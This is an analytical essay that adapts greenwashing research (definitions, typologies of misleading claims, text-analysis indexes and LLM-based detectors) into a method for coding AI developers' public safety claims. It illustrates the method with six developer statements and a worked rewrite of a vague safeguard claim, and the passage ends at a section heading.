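# Greenwashing Research as a Guide to Judging AI Safety Claims

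## What greenwashing is and why AI safety claims are compared with it

Greenwashing is communication that makes a company, product or process look greener than it is, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The word plays on "whitewashing". Jay Westerveld, an environmentalist who was then a student, coined it in a 1986 term paper that described a resort in Fiji, where a note asked guests to reuse their towels to help protect the oceans and reefs. The resort was building more bungalows at the time, and reusing towels also saved it laundry costs, according to Mongabay-India's *What is greenwashing* (2022). The American environmental group NRDC says in *What Is Greenwashing?* that the hotel stood near sensitive island ecosystems. The Oxford English Dictionary added the word in 1999.

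In the decades since, researchers, regulators and courts have developed many methods for classifying, detecting and punishing such claims. More recently, people who follow artificial intelligence have applied the idea of greenwashing to companies that say they build AI safely. How well the idea applies to them depends on what greenwashing is and why firms do it.

### How researchers define it

Two definitions from 2011 still frame much of the research. In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) define greenwashing as selective disclosure, in which a firm publishes accurate good news about its environmental or social record and withholds the bad, so that outsiders think better of it than they should. One of their examples is the cruise company Royal Caribbean, which cited its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of progress. It had the systems on only 3 of its 26 ships, the ones that sailed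 in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

Their other example is a US Department of Energy programme that let electric utilities report cuts in greenhouse gases either for the whole company or project by project. Between 1995 and 2003, participating utilities reported reductions even though their actual emissions rose, whereas utilities outside the programme cut their emissions. Participants broke no rules, because the programme allowed a firm to report its successful projects without reporting its total emissions.

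In *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, Delmas and Burbano (2011) define greenwashing as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about that performance. They classify firms as "green" or "brown" by performance and "vocal" or "silent" by communication, and the greenwashers are the vocal brown firms. A firm can become a greenwasher if its performance declines while its advertising continues, or if it starts to advertise a record that was already bad. They concentrate on the second route because a firm can change what it says much faster than what it does. Their examples include General Electric, which ran its "Ecomagination" campaign while lobbying against new clean-air requirements, and ten LG refrigerator models that carried the government-backed Energy Star label based on incorrect energy figures.

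The two definitions classify some cases differently. LG's wrong figures count as greenwashing for Delmas and Burbano, but Lyon and Maxwell treat false statements as disinformation instead. A company with a good overall record that hides one bad spill would be a greenwasher for Lyon and Maxwell and a green firm for Delmas and Burbano. The definitions also require different evidence. Applying Lyon and Maxwell's definition requires finding an omission that matters, while applying Delmas and Burbano's requires a measure of the firm's overall performance, which is usually harder to get.

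Koch and Denner (2025) found 646 definitions of greenwashing in their scoping review, *What is greenwashing*. The definitions came from 332 articles in 174 journals, selected from 1,923 publications found in five databases. The review sorts them by whether they describe a process or an outcome. Process definitions describe what a company does when it communicates, such as misleading people or leaving things out, while outcome definitions describe the resulting gap between talk and practice. Many definitions include elements of both. Some form of deceptiveness appears in 72.4% of them, the selective presentation of good news in 26.6%, and a gap in 38.9%. Koch and Denner's own definition combines process and outcome by requiring that false, vague, irrelevant or selective information make the organization look greener than it is. They call it greenhushing when firms make themselves look less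 green than they are.

Only 11.1% of the definitions mention intention. Some scholars insist on it, but a definition without intent is far easier for outsiders to use because they can compare a company's claim with its record. Proving what the people who wrote the claim believed usually takes internal documents, which tend to become public through court cases, if at all.

### Why misleading claims pay

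A person who eats a yogurt learns how it tastes, but not where the milk came from or how much carbon the dairy emitted. Economists call such products credence goods, meaning that buyers cannot check the quality even after the purchase. In *Silent Greenwashing* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), a summary of his own model, the economist Julien Manili argues that this lack of feedback leaves room for wishful thinking, because experience never corrects overly optimistic beliefs.

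His example is a yogurt in a French supermarket, where shoppers prefer local milk for ecological reasons. The label reads "Organic yogurt" and gives no origin. A careful shopper reasons that the milk cannot be French, since the seller would have advertised it. A less careful shopper assumes that it is French. Because some shoppers can be fooled, sellers of Spanish and New Zealand milk both profit from leaving out the origin. The careful shopper therefore cannot tell which of the two countries the milk comes from and guesses Spain, the more agreeable possibility. If the milk came from New Zealand, the label has misled both shoppers without stating anything false.

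This also hurts honest producers. A shopper who believes that both yogurts are French will buy the cheaper one. The careful shopper underestimates the difference and may decide that it isn't worth the extra money. In the extreme case, dirty producers drive clean ones out of business, however much buyers care. The economist George Akerlof used the term "market for lemons" for markets that fail in this way because buyers cannot tell good quality from bad. In Manili's model, free voluntary certification does not fully solve the problem, because buyers stay too optimistic about unlabelled products.

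Cost pushes the same way. Marketing is a cheap substitute for research into cleaner products, and it works sooner.

Manili's argument is a theoretical model, and his evidence for it is mostly indirect. Some of it comes from the car market, where the problem is absent because buyers can see whether an engine is electric. There, a rise in environmental concern has spurred green innovation as much as a large increase in fuel prices. He also cites an experiment on genetically modified food in which switching from voluntary to mandatory disclosure almost doubled the market share of the unmodified products. Both results fit the idea that buyers act on what they can see.

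### Who makes AI safety claims, and where

The companies at issue are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose AI system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. A frontier developer trains such a system or substantially extends what an existing one can do. A company that only builds someone else's model into its own product is not a frontier developer.

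A safety claim is any public statement by an AI developer about the safety of its models, its safeguards or its own conduct. Developers make these claims in system cards, which are reports published with a model that describe its tests, risks and safeguards. They also make them in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. Executives make claims in interviews, speeches and blog posts, usually in looser language and to a much larger audience. Claims also appear in securities filings, the documents a company must give regulators and investors when it sells shares to the public. The language in these filings is drier, and a false statement in one can bring legal liability.

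The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, illustrates what is at stake in these documents. Several developers released new models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. A reader of such an announcement has to trust both the test that raised the concern and the safeguard meant to address it.

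### Why the comparison mostly holds

Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can soon tell whether it writes well, but drafting letters will never show whether the same model would help a stranger plan a cyberattack, or whether the developer protects it from theft. Published documents are of limited help. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Most outside assessors (people or organizations that check a company's claims but are not employed by it) rely on the same public information.

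Developers also have the motive. The same company decides whether a system is too risky to release and competes on speed and market position. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. A developer gives up far less by writing that safety comes first than by delaying a launch.

They also expect the lemons problem, in which responsible developers pay for real safety work and less cautious ones can make similar claims for less. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated market in which people choose among AI systems of hidden quality, and some bad systems still score well in external tests. The results suggest that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption, provided that a low score reliably marks a bad system. But the experiment concerns whether a tool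 works well for the person who picks it. Much of the harm from unsafe AI would fall on people who never chose the product, and better-informed buyers would not necessarily protect them.

A dairy knows where its milk comes from, but an AI developer may not know how safe its model is. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that the trustworthiness of general-purpose AI "can only be imperfectly tested instead of guaranteed". They also argue that safety claims became acceptable more because of the practices around tools such as red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) than because of what the tools could deliver. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise calls current risk management techniques "improving but insufficient". A developer can therefore overstate its model's safety while sincerely believing the claim, which is another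 reason to leave intent out of the definition.

A company's silence is also harder to interpret when the product is AI. A dairy has no good reason to hide where its milk comes from, so a shopper who is suspicious when it does is usually right. AI developers have good reasons to withhold some information, because a detailed account of how a model might assist with a biological weapon could itself assist someone. But a company can use the same excuse to withhold findings that are merely embarrassing, so it would be a mistake to treat every gap in a system card as an admission or to assume that every gap is prudent.

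### Safetywashing and AI washing

Safetywashing is communication that makes an AI developer, model or research result look safer than it is. Adam Scholl proposed the word in *Safetywashing* (2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong. He began with an example of greenwashing, a two-acre butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron. By his account, Chevron spent little on the butterflies and many millions on television advertisements about them. He noted that these figures came from a single critical book and might be misleading. His AI example was a start-up that was training models to operate every kind of software interface and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but admitted that he knew it only from its website. He expected safetywashing to become more common as the field attracted money and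 attention.

In January 2023 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum made nearly the same proposal. Its author noticed Scholl's post only after writing a draft. The new post applied the term to companies as well as products. Under its definition, a developer safetywashes if it gives the false impression that safety is one of its priorities, for instance by publicizing a safety team that has little power. The term may be older than both posts, since a commenter under Scholl's remembered hearing it in AI ethics circles in 2018. By 2024 the term had reached the research literature, in a paper co-written by Dan Hendrycks at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS on whether AI safety benchmarks measure safety progress at all. Later work on testing, such as *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), cites that paper.

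The similar-sounding term "AI washing" has a different meaning. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, defines it as exaggerating or falsely advertising the use of AI, as when a firm relabels an ordinary rules-based workflow "AI-powered". Its best-known form is a pitch to investors. Dhanorkar (2026) uses the shoe company Allbirds as an example in *Allbirds' 600% stock surge says a lot about how 'AI washing' became the new greenwashing*. The term has since also come to mean blaming AI for job cuts that a company makes for financial reasons, as PYMNTS reports in *AI Layoff News Sparks 'AI Washing' Worries*.

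AI washing and safetywashing overlap when a company publishes an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audit behind it. Elsayed lists this as a type of AI washing, and a frontier developer that did it would also be safetywashing. Otherwise the two practices exaggerate different things, and AI washing is generally easier to expose. An engineer with access can check whether a product contains a machine-learning model today, whereas a model's safety depends partly on rare events that have not happened yet. Regulators have already penalized AI washing, but those cases are a poor guide to how a safety claim would fare.

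### Four conditions for transfer

Methods for judging environmental claims rely on facts about the environment and environmental law that may have no equivalent in AI. Four questions are worth asking before applying one of these methods to an AI developer, though few methods need a yes to all four.

1. Is there an agreed measure of harm? Without one, nobody can show that a claim is wrong. In 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the retailer Kmart over "biodegradable" plates that may well have broken down in compost, though not in the landfills where such plates usually end up.
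2. Are there data that the company does not control? A check that uses only the company's chosen figures will repeat its omissions. The American utilities' reports looked fine until someone set them beside total emissions.
3. Are there enough comparable cases? One firm's record means little without others to hold it against. The utilities had non-participants for comparison, and an environmental marketing firm, TerraChoice, could survey 2,219 products in 2009. There are only a handful of frontier developers.
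4. Is someone able to impose a penalty? If exposure costs nothing, a company has little reason to change what it says. Delmas and Burbano count 37 FTC cases over environmental claims from 1990 to 2000, then none until five in 2009, and they regard weak and uncertain regulation as the main driver of greenwashing. Activists can punish a company too, through boycotts and bad publicity.

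## Sorting a claim by the way it could mislead

Before checking a claim, it helps to know how it might mislead, because a missing fact and a broken promise call for different evidence. Researchers have drawn up several typologies for this purpose, some for single statements and others for whole companies.

### From seven sins to thirteen themes

The best-known list comes from TerraChoice, the marketing firm behind the 2009 survey of 2,219 products. It names "seven sins of greenwashing":

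- **Hidden trade-off:** calling a product green because of a few attributes while ignoring its other effects.
- **No proof:** offering no evidence that a buyer could easily find.
- **Vagueness:** using words with no clear meaning, such as "eco-friendly".
- **Irrelevance:** advertising something true but useless, such as the absence of a substance that the law already bans.
- **Lesser of two evils:** praising the greener version of a harmful product, such as an organic cigarette.
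- **Worshipping false labels:** displaying a seal that looks like an independent endorsement and isn't one.
- **Fibbing:** saying something false.

According to Lyon and Montgomery's (2015) research review, *The Means and End of Greenwash*, TerraChoice found at least one sin in 98% of the products. In an earlier survey, published in 2007, only one of 1,018 products passed.

TerraChoice's test can't help a shopper choose between products when nearly all of them fail it. Much of the problem is the hidden trade-off, a category that covers almost any claim about a single attribute. Still, there is evidence that narrow claims mislead people. Lyon and Montgomery describe a survey of 3,777 people for the US Federal Trade Commission, in which 27% assumed that a product labelled "green" had no environmental drawbacks. When the label gave recycled material as the reason, 31% still assumed that the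 product had other green qualities. TerraChoice's list is therefore a good guide to how a label might mislead, but the 98% failure rate is little help in judging how bad any one product is.

Delmas and Burbano instead sort companies on a grid, as green or brown and as vocal or silent about their environmental performance. The grid is useful for deciding whose advertising to read most closely. Lyon and Montgomery object that it works only if a firm's whole environmental record can be summed up as good or bad. Such a summary is harder in AI, where a developer might have strong safeguards against weapons misuse but poor protection against theft of its models. Without an agreed overall measure of safety, nobody can place that developer on the grid.

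Lyon and Montgomery's own list has seven varieties, distinguished mostly by the form the message takes:

- selective disclosure
- empty claims and policies
- dubious certificates and labels
- endorsements from co-opted campaign groups
- ineffective voluntary programmes
- misleading narratives
- misleading images

This list helps the reader find misleading material that a search for false sentences would miss. Shell once used a picture of a smokestack with flowers growing out of it, and Mazda used Dr. Seuss's Lorax to endorse its engines. The same act can belong on the list for one company but not for another. Early members of Climate Leaders, a voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency, cut their carbon footprints more than non-members did, but late joiners did not. Lyon and Montgomery do not consider their list complete, and they accept that one annual report can fit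 several headings.

Nemes, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Framework to Assess Greenwashing*, merged these lists and several others into 13 themes under three headings. "Impact" covers whether the benefit is real, "alignment" covers whether the rest of the organization acts consistently with the claim, and "communication" covers whether the wording is clear and accurate. A user of the framework answers a series of questions about one claim with "no", "likely", "yes" or "unknown".

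The answer sheet, Ivey Business School's *Integrated Framework of Greenwashing*, gives detailed guidance, for example on claims that cover only part of a product's life cycle. The answer is "no" if the company discloses the gap and has provisions for covering the rest, "likely" if it discloses the gap but has no such provisions, and "yes" if it hides the gap.

A claim counts as greenwashing if a coder answers "yes" to any of the framework's 28 questions. Nemes and colleagues did not weight the questions, because any choice of weights would be subjective and equal weights would treat an outright lie as no worse than jargon. But this rule inflates the count. If a coder wrongly answered "yes" one time in ten, independently on each question, about 95% of honest claims would fail at least one (1 − 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.95). The actual rate of false alarms is probably much lower, because real errors are not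 independent and researchers often use only some of the questions, but it still rises with every question added.

The published counts are very high. Trellis' *Why greenwashing studies create a catch-22 for companies* describes a study by Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues that classified 98% of more than 1,200 statements from 33 large meat and dairy companies as greenwashing. Another study found that 96% of climate commitments by 3,500 companies failed at least one of seven indicators. Katie Anderson of the Environmental Defense Fund objects that climate progress is almost always incremental, and that the method treats incremental statements as suspect. Jacquet concedes that the statements "are not equal" in gravity, but she values the count as a benchmark for later years. That use seems fair, but the count is a poor way to single out a company.

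Hill, Nemes and colleagues (2025) carried out the first empirical test of the tool in *Testing the greenwashing assessment framework* and proposed a revision. The online version, Climate Social Science Network's *Greenwashing Assessment Framework*, has twelve themes and only yes-or-no questions. The theme once called "lies" is now "falsehoods" and covers any claim that accessible information cannot substantiate, so it could include a true statement without a reference. One question about certificates also seems to be missing a negative, because its current wording counts a certifier as greenwashing if people can challenge the certifier through a proper complaints procedure.

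### Policies that are carried out and do not work

Most of these lists are meant to catch a company that does less than it says, but a company can also do exactly what it says and achieve nothing by it. Lyon and Montgomery take this distinction from Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, who described two kinds of decoupling in 2012. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization does not carry out its policy. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy does not serve its aim. For example, a company might adopt biofuels to slow global warming when it is unclear that they help.

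Bromley and Powell expected scrutiny to push organizations from policy–practice decoupling towards means–ends decoupling. Outsiders can increasingly see whether a policy is in operation, so claiming a policy that isn't in operation is riskier for an organization than running a cheap one that achieves little.

*Type I and II Greenwashing* (Feix, Gruban and De Fauconberg, 2024) applies the distinction to what companies say. Type I greenwashing exaggerates what the company does, and Type II exaggerates what its actions achieve. An airline that overstates how much "sustainable aviation fuel" it burns commits Type I greenwashing. An airline that reports the amount correctly, but suggests that such fuels can make aviation as a whole sustainable, commits Type II. That suggestion is misleading because making and transporting the fuels still emits carbon dioxide, and producing them at scale would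 take enormous amounts of farmland.

Reporting rules are much better at catching an airline that reports a wrong figure than one that makes a misleading claim based on correct figures. Standards such as those of the Global Reporting Initiative require companies to document their actions and the direct results, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide saved, but offer far less guidance on claims about the effect on the climate as a whole. An auditor can therefore confirm every number in a report without examining the claim that misleads. Stricter rules could even make this worse if companies and their auditors concentrate on the figures and nobody checks the broader claim about the climate.

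Type II greenwashing works through three devices. The first is to put the aim in the name, as in "sustainable aviation fuel", which makes it awkward to argue that the fuel is not sustainable. The second is to blur the aim, as companies do when they call sustainability a "journey" and never say where it ends. The third is to suggest a causal link that is weak or absent. For example, by 2017, less than two years after the United Nations adopted its Sustainable Development Goals, 43% of the world's 250 largest companies mentioned them in their reports. Few could have redesigned their activities around the goals so quickly, and research suggests that many filed existing projects under them. Much of this is habit, as when airlines, banks and public authorities say "sustainable aviation fuel" because it is the usual term.

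Means–ends decoupling is especially hard to judge in AI. A commenter made a similar point in objecting to *Beware safety-washing*, the January 2023 forum post that applied the term to companies. The commenter wrote that one can measure a company's emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. This uncertainty protects honest developers from unfair accusations, but it also protects developers whose measures are mostly for show.

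The tests themselves can be at fault. Uluırmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, warn that reported safety metrics can improve while the properties they are meant to represent do not. *Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, defines its title term as the systematic overestimation of language models' safety by current evaluations. It describes five mechanisms, cites published evidence for each, and combines them in an audit rubric, the Safety Washing Index. It also distinguishes a structural gap between test results and real behaviour from ordinary distribution shift, in which a model receives inputs unlike those in the test.

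The paper's main addition is that a claim can mislead because of a flaw that existed before anyone wrote the press release. A developer may quote a benchmark score accurately, hide nothing, and still give a false impression because the benchmark makes every model look safer than it is. A coder who looked only for bad wording or broken promises would not flag that claim.

### A coding sheet for AI safety claims

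The table below turns these typologies into eight questions about a single claim. A "yes" always signals a problem.

| Type | Question | Environmental counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Does the claim leave out a known fact that would change a reader's view? | Selective disclosure, hidden trade-off |
| Uncheckable | Is the claim too vague to test, or is its evidence out of reach? | Vagueness, no proof |
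| Flattering comparison | Does the claim impress only beside a weak rival, an older model or a legal minimum? | Lesser of two evils, irrelevance |
| Borrowed authority | Does it imply outside approval that nobody independent gave? | False labels, co-opted endorsements |
| Not carried out | Has the developer failed to do what it said? | Policy–practice decoupling |
| Unproven means | Does the claim credit a measure with more safety than the evidence supports? | Means–ends decoupling |
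| Contradiction | Does the developer's other conduct, including its lobbying, conflict with the claim? | Political spin |
| False | Is a stated fact wrong? | Fibbing |

The coder copies the claim word for word, notes its date and where it appeared, and answers "yes", "likely", "no" or "unknown" for each type, with the evidence beside each answer. An "unknown" should stay "unknown", since developers sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. A claim that states its own limits gets a "no" for omission, much as in the scheme of Nemes and colleagues. The coder doesn't add up a total score, because one false statement matters more than three vague ones, and because the types overlap and a sum would count some faults twice.

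### Six statements from six developers

These statements illustrate different types. They are not a random sample, so the number of problems among them is not evidence of how often developers mislead.

**xAI, February 10, 2025.** Elon Musk's AI company published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, launched its Grok 4 model in July, and published the finished framework in August. The promise is therefore coded as *not carried out*. It is the easiest of the six to code because it had a date. The delay is not evidence about the quality of the finished framework.

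When Google introduced its first Gemini models on December 6, 2023, it wrote that Gemini had "the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google AI model to date". That may well be true, but it compares Gemini only with Google's own earlier models. Google also describes how much testing took place, not what the tests found, and a model could do badly in a very comprehensive evaluation. The claim is a *flattering comparison* and likely also a case of *unproven means*, since many readers will take the amount of testing as a sign of safety.

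**Safe Superintelligence, June 19, 2024.** Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, and two co-founders announced a company that would "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". They gave no measure by which anyone could tell whether safety was ahead. *Uncheckable: yes.* The company's name also resembles "sustainable aviation fuel", in that it describes a product nobody had built by the result its makers hoped for. "Responsible scaling policy", Anthropic's name for its safety framework, has a milder version of the same problem. *Unproven means: likely.*

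In his July 23, 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that openly released models should be significantly safer with respect to unintended harm because many people can examine them. Outside scrutiny does find faults, but Meta cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so finding a fault does not fix it everywhere. The claim likely belongs in the "unproven means" category, though a coder impressed by the security record of open-source software might answer "no".

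In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 8, 2023), Anthropic explained that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". A year later it launched Claude 3 Opus and advertised that the model outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. One coder might see a contradiction, since a leading model pushes rivals to move faster. Another might reply that the sentence was about publishing research, and that the same essay argued for doing safety work on frontier models. This claim is coded as a likely contradiction, with both readings noted.

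**OpenAI, July 17, 2025.** When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, it said it would treat the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry under its safety framework and apply the matching safeguards. It also said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI named the danger and the threshold, and admitted what it did not know. The claim is rated *clean* because none of the eight questions reveals a problem. A claim that the safeguards work would need its own sheet.

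### How far to trust the labels

Other coders would answer some of these questions differently. Lyon and Montgomery point out that whether a message misleads depends partly on who reads it, and a trusting reader will draw conclusions that a sceptic won't. Two people should therefore code each claim separately and publish their disagreements along with the result. If they keep disagreeing about the same question, it probably needs rewriting.

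Statistical methods can help with large collections. In *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing*, Kubinec and Mahajan (2025) looked for greenwashing in 11 million social and political advertisements on Meta's platforms. They combined language models and human coders with item response theory, a family of methods, also used to score exams, that estimate a hidden trait from many imperfect answers. AI developers publish enough statements to try something similar, though the statements would come from very few companies.

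The sheet has no questions about intent. xAI may have missed its deadline through overwork or indifference, and the public record does not show which.

None of the six statements got a "yes" for "false", the only answer that means the coder found a developer's statement untrue. People can easily lose this distinction when they repeat the results. Trellis notes that researchers using the Nemes framework tend to speak of "indicators" or "risk", whereas a *New Scientist* headline about the meat and dairy study said that 98 per cent of the pledges "are greenwashing". Anyone who publishes a coded AI claim can make this less likely by giving the reason before the label. For example, readers can check the statement "Google compared Gemini only with its own earlier models", and Google can respond to it.

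## Testing whether the wording can be checked

Some claims are so vague that no evidence could count against them. The coding sheet calls these "uncheckable". It makes sense to identify them early, because a coder can't judge whether a claim is false without knowing what it means. Greenwashing researchers have studied vague wording by having lawyers read claims one at a time and by using computers to sort thousands of company reports.

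### What lawyers made of 150 green claims

*Environmental claims in the EU* (McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues, 2020), a study for the European Commission, covered 1,305 products and services in web shops and 1,616 advertisements across 15 countries. Mystery shoppers and analysts looked at these first. Legal experts then examined 150 of the claims, spending about a day on each. They asked whether the claim was clear, whether it was accurate, and whether the seller had backed it with evidence the public could check. They counted a claim as misleading if it failed any of the three tests.

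Eighty of the 150 claims failed (53.3%). The experts judged 54 unclear, 47 inaccurate and 61 (about 40%) unsubstantiated, and 31 were all three. The unclear claims mostly relied on words such as "natural", "sustainable" and "eco". The EU has since moved to ban generic claims of this sort. The whole claim in one bottled water advertisement was "we bring nature where you least expect it". By contrast, the experts found a chicken advertisement perfectly clear because it said that chicken causes a tenth of beef's carbon dioxide emissions.

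The 53.3% comes from a sample in which McGuinn and colleagues deliberately favoured claims that the shoppers and analysts already found suspicious, and gave low priority to claims tied to official labels. It therefore can't be read as a share of environmental claims across the EU, which is how the European Commission's *Green Claims Directive* (2023) cited it when proposing new rules. The study's random first stage is a better guide to the market, although it relies on quick impressions. In that stage, 23% of all the pages and advertisements had at least one potentially misleading claim, which was more than half of those that made an explicit claim. The European Commission (2021) also reported a separate check of 344 claims, which found vague and general statements in 37% of them, but those claims too had already looked dubious.

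A vague claim can still be true. Twelve of the 80 misleading claims were accurate and substantiated, and were misleading only because they were unclear. The experts also disagreed about clarity and sometimes gave opposite verdicts on very similar claims.

### Counting words and numbers

The simplest automated method is to count words. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, did this with 424 articles from OpenAI's website. "Safe" and its variants appeared 687 times in 2024, while "ethics" and its variants appeared seven times. The counts show what OpenAI prefers to talk about, but "safety" could appear in a promise, a warning or a job title.

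In *Measuring climate credibility?*, Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026) built an index by dividing each firm's growth in emissions by how much its executives had talked about climate on the previous year's calls with investors. They don't call the index a measure of greenwashing, because a word count cannot show whether a passage contains a promise. Firms with high scores had a lower share of bank debt, but the link shrank by about four-fifths and lost statistical significance once the analysis compared each firm with itself over time.

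Counting numbers and targets gets closer to what a reader needs. A program can flag percentages, units and phrases such as "by 2030", then calculate the share of a company's commitments that contain one. This method takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it is also easy to fool. A program that looks for numbers would accept an advertisement in the EU study that said a hybrid car used "10 times less" fuel than a petrol car, even though the advertisement didn't explain how the company had worked that out.

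### The cheap-talk index

Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker nothing to make. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, measure it with a language model called ClimateBERT instead of a word list. The method has four steps:

1. Take a small general-purpose language model, which has already learned from ordinary text how words are used.
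2. Train it further on about two million paragraphs from news, research abstracts and company reports, so that it learns the vocabulary of climate change.
3. Show it paragraphs that people have labelled, so that it learns to recognize commitments and to tell specific ones from non-specific ones. "Specific" here means numerical and quantifiable.
4. Run it on a company's annual report and divide the number of non-specific commitments by the number of all commitments.

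A report with 20 paragraphs of commitments, 12 of them non-specific, would score 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6.

Bingler and colleagues applied the index to 14,584 annual reports from 1,543 large companies. Between 2010 and 2020, climate commitments rose by nearly 20% and cheap talk by almost 80%. Companies that publicly supported the TCFD, a set of voluntary reporting guidelines, had somewhat more cheap talk than others. Companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, an investor group that presses individual firms about their climate plans, scored roughly four to six percentage points lower. That fits the idea that persistent questions from investors produce more detail than a voluntary standard does, but doesn't prove it.

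The index's record as a predictor is mixed. Bingler and colleagues found no significant link between cheap talk and emissions growth over the full period from 2010 to 2020, but they did find one from 2017 to 2020, when companies with more cheap talk increased their total emissions more. Companies with high scores also got more bad environmental press the following year, again more clearly in the later period. A link that appears only in the last four years is weaker evidence than one that holds throughout. Even in those years, the model explained only about 7% of the variation in emissions growth, with country, sector and year taken into account. An investor could reasonably use the index to decide which of 1,500 reports to read closely, but it is a poor basis for accusing any one company.

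It would also be hard to apply to AI. According to the *Dataset Card for climate_specificity*, the labels behind the specificity step cover 1,000 paragraphs for training and 320 for testing, all about climate, so somebody would have to label a new set about AI safety. ClimateBERT's *Model Card for distilroberta-base-climate-specificity* warns that the classifier may not perform well on single sentences, which is the form many safety claims take. And an index that works by comparing 1,500 companies would be much less useful with only a handful of frontier developers.

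### Large language models as judges

Larger language models can judge a claim directly and give reasons, but it is hard to say how good their verdicts are. In *Detecting Greenwashing*, Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (2025) surveyed 61 works and found near-perfect results on easy tasks, such as recognizing that a text is about climate. Simple keyword lists often did surprisingly well on these tasks too. Telling specific commitments from vague ones remained difficult, partly because the people who label the examples often disagree.

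The survey found no dataset of verified greenwashing cases. Most studies therefore test whether a model agrees with human labels on a related task, not whether it catches companies that mislead. *EmeraldMind* (Kaoukis, Koufopoulos and colleagues, 2025) does cite one collection drawn from news reports and regulators' records, but describes it as too small for wide use and instead introduces a test set of 620 partly synthetic claims.

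A high accuracy figure can mean very little. If one advertisement in ten is greenwashing, a program that never flags greenwashing will be right 90% of the time. Calamai and colleagues found that only a minority of studies compare their models with such a simple baseline. EmeraldMind, the system that Kaoukis and colleagues built, can decline to answer when it lacks evidence. That is sensible, but a system that answered only the 62 easiest of the 620 claims and got 59 right could report 95% accuracy. Kaoukis and colleagues therefore argue that evaluations should also consider how many claims a system judges and how well it justifies its verdicts. EmeraldMind gets its evidence from companies' own sustainability reports, so it can detect when an advertisement contradicts the report but not when information is missing from both.

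In their large study of Meta advertisements, Kubinec and Mahajan compared language models with three research assistants who coded 1,000 advertisements. The models labelled far more advertisements as greenwashing than the assistants did. The model that agreed best with the assistants was a version of Llama that is tiny by current standards. Today's models may well do better, but without verified cases nobody can show by how much.

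Braun, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection*, say that existing models typically rely on surface patterns, which don't carry over well to new material. They trained a model to place statements on a scale from concrete action to ambiguous claim, and it performed better than standard methods on unfamiliar categories. They also report a trade-off, since a more rigid structure can make the model generalize less well.

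Results also depend on what a study counts. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), a language-model study of corporate climate reporting, found that 77.6% of firms gave specific, verifiable disclosures. This figure isn't directly comparable with the cheap-talk index, because it is a share of firms, whereas the index is a share of the commitments within each report. A company that publishes one precise target among many vague ones could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

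### Four questions to ask by hand

Since there are so few frontier developers, a person can simply read their important claims one at a time. Four questions are enough to tell whether a claim is checkable:

1. What exactly does the developer claim?
2. About which system?
3. How did anyone measure it?
4. What result would prove it false?

The sentence "We tested our new model rigorously and gave it robust safeguards against misuse" is invented but typical, and it fails on all four counts. "Misuse" could be anything from spam to sabotage, and "robust" could mean that the model refuses bad requests or that the company bans people who make them. A first revision, "Our new model refuses to write ransomware" (software that locks a victim's files until they pay), limits the claim to one meaning.

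The claim still doesn't specify which system it covers. Developers often test several versions before a launch, and a refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter. The second revision therefore specifies the release and the filters: "Model A, as released in our app on June 1 with its filters on, refuses to write ransomware."

Adding the measurement means changing the claim. Suppose ten outside security testers spent 40 hours each trying to get ransomware out of the model. They can report what happened in those 400 hours, but they can't show that the model always refuses, so the word "refuses" has to go. The final version is: "In May, ten outside testers spent a total of 400 hours trying to get working ransomware from Model A, using the version and filters we released on June 1. We decided beforehand that one program able to lock the files on a test computer would count as a failure.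 The testers produced no such program."

This wording passes because the testers' records could show it to be false. It is also longer and less impressive than the original, which may be why companies seldom write this way. Readers can see what the test leaves out, such as an attacker who works for 4,000 hours. The developer can describe the effort and the pass mark without publishing the prompts, so it reveals nothing dangerous.

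Some claims can be checked without an experiment. xAI promised a revised framework within three months, so readers only had to see whether it appeared by then. Safe Superintelligence's pledge to keep safety "ahead" of capabilities fails on the third and fourth questions.

### Thresholds in words and thresholds in numbers

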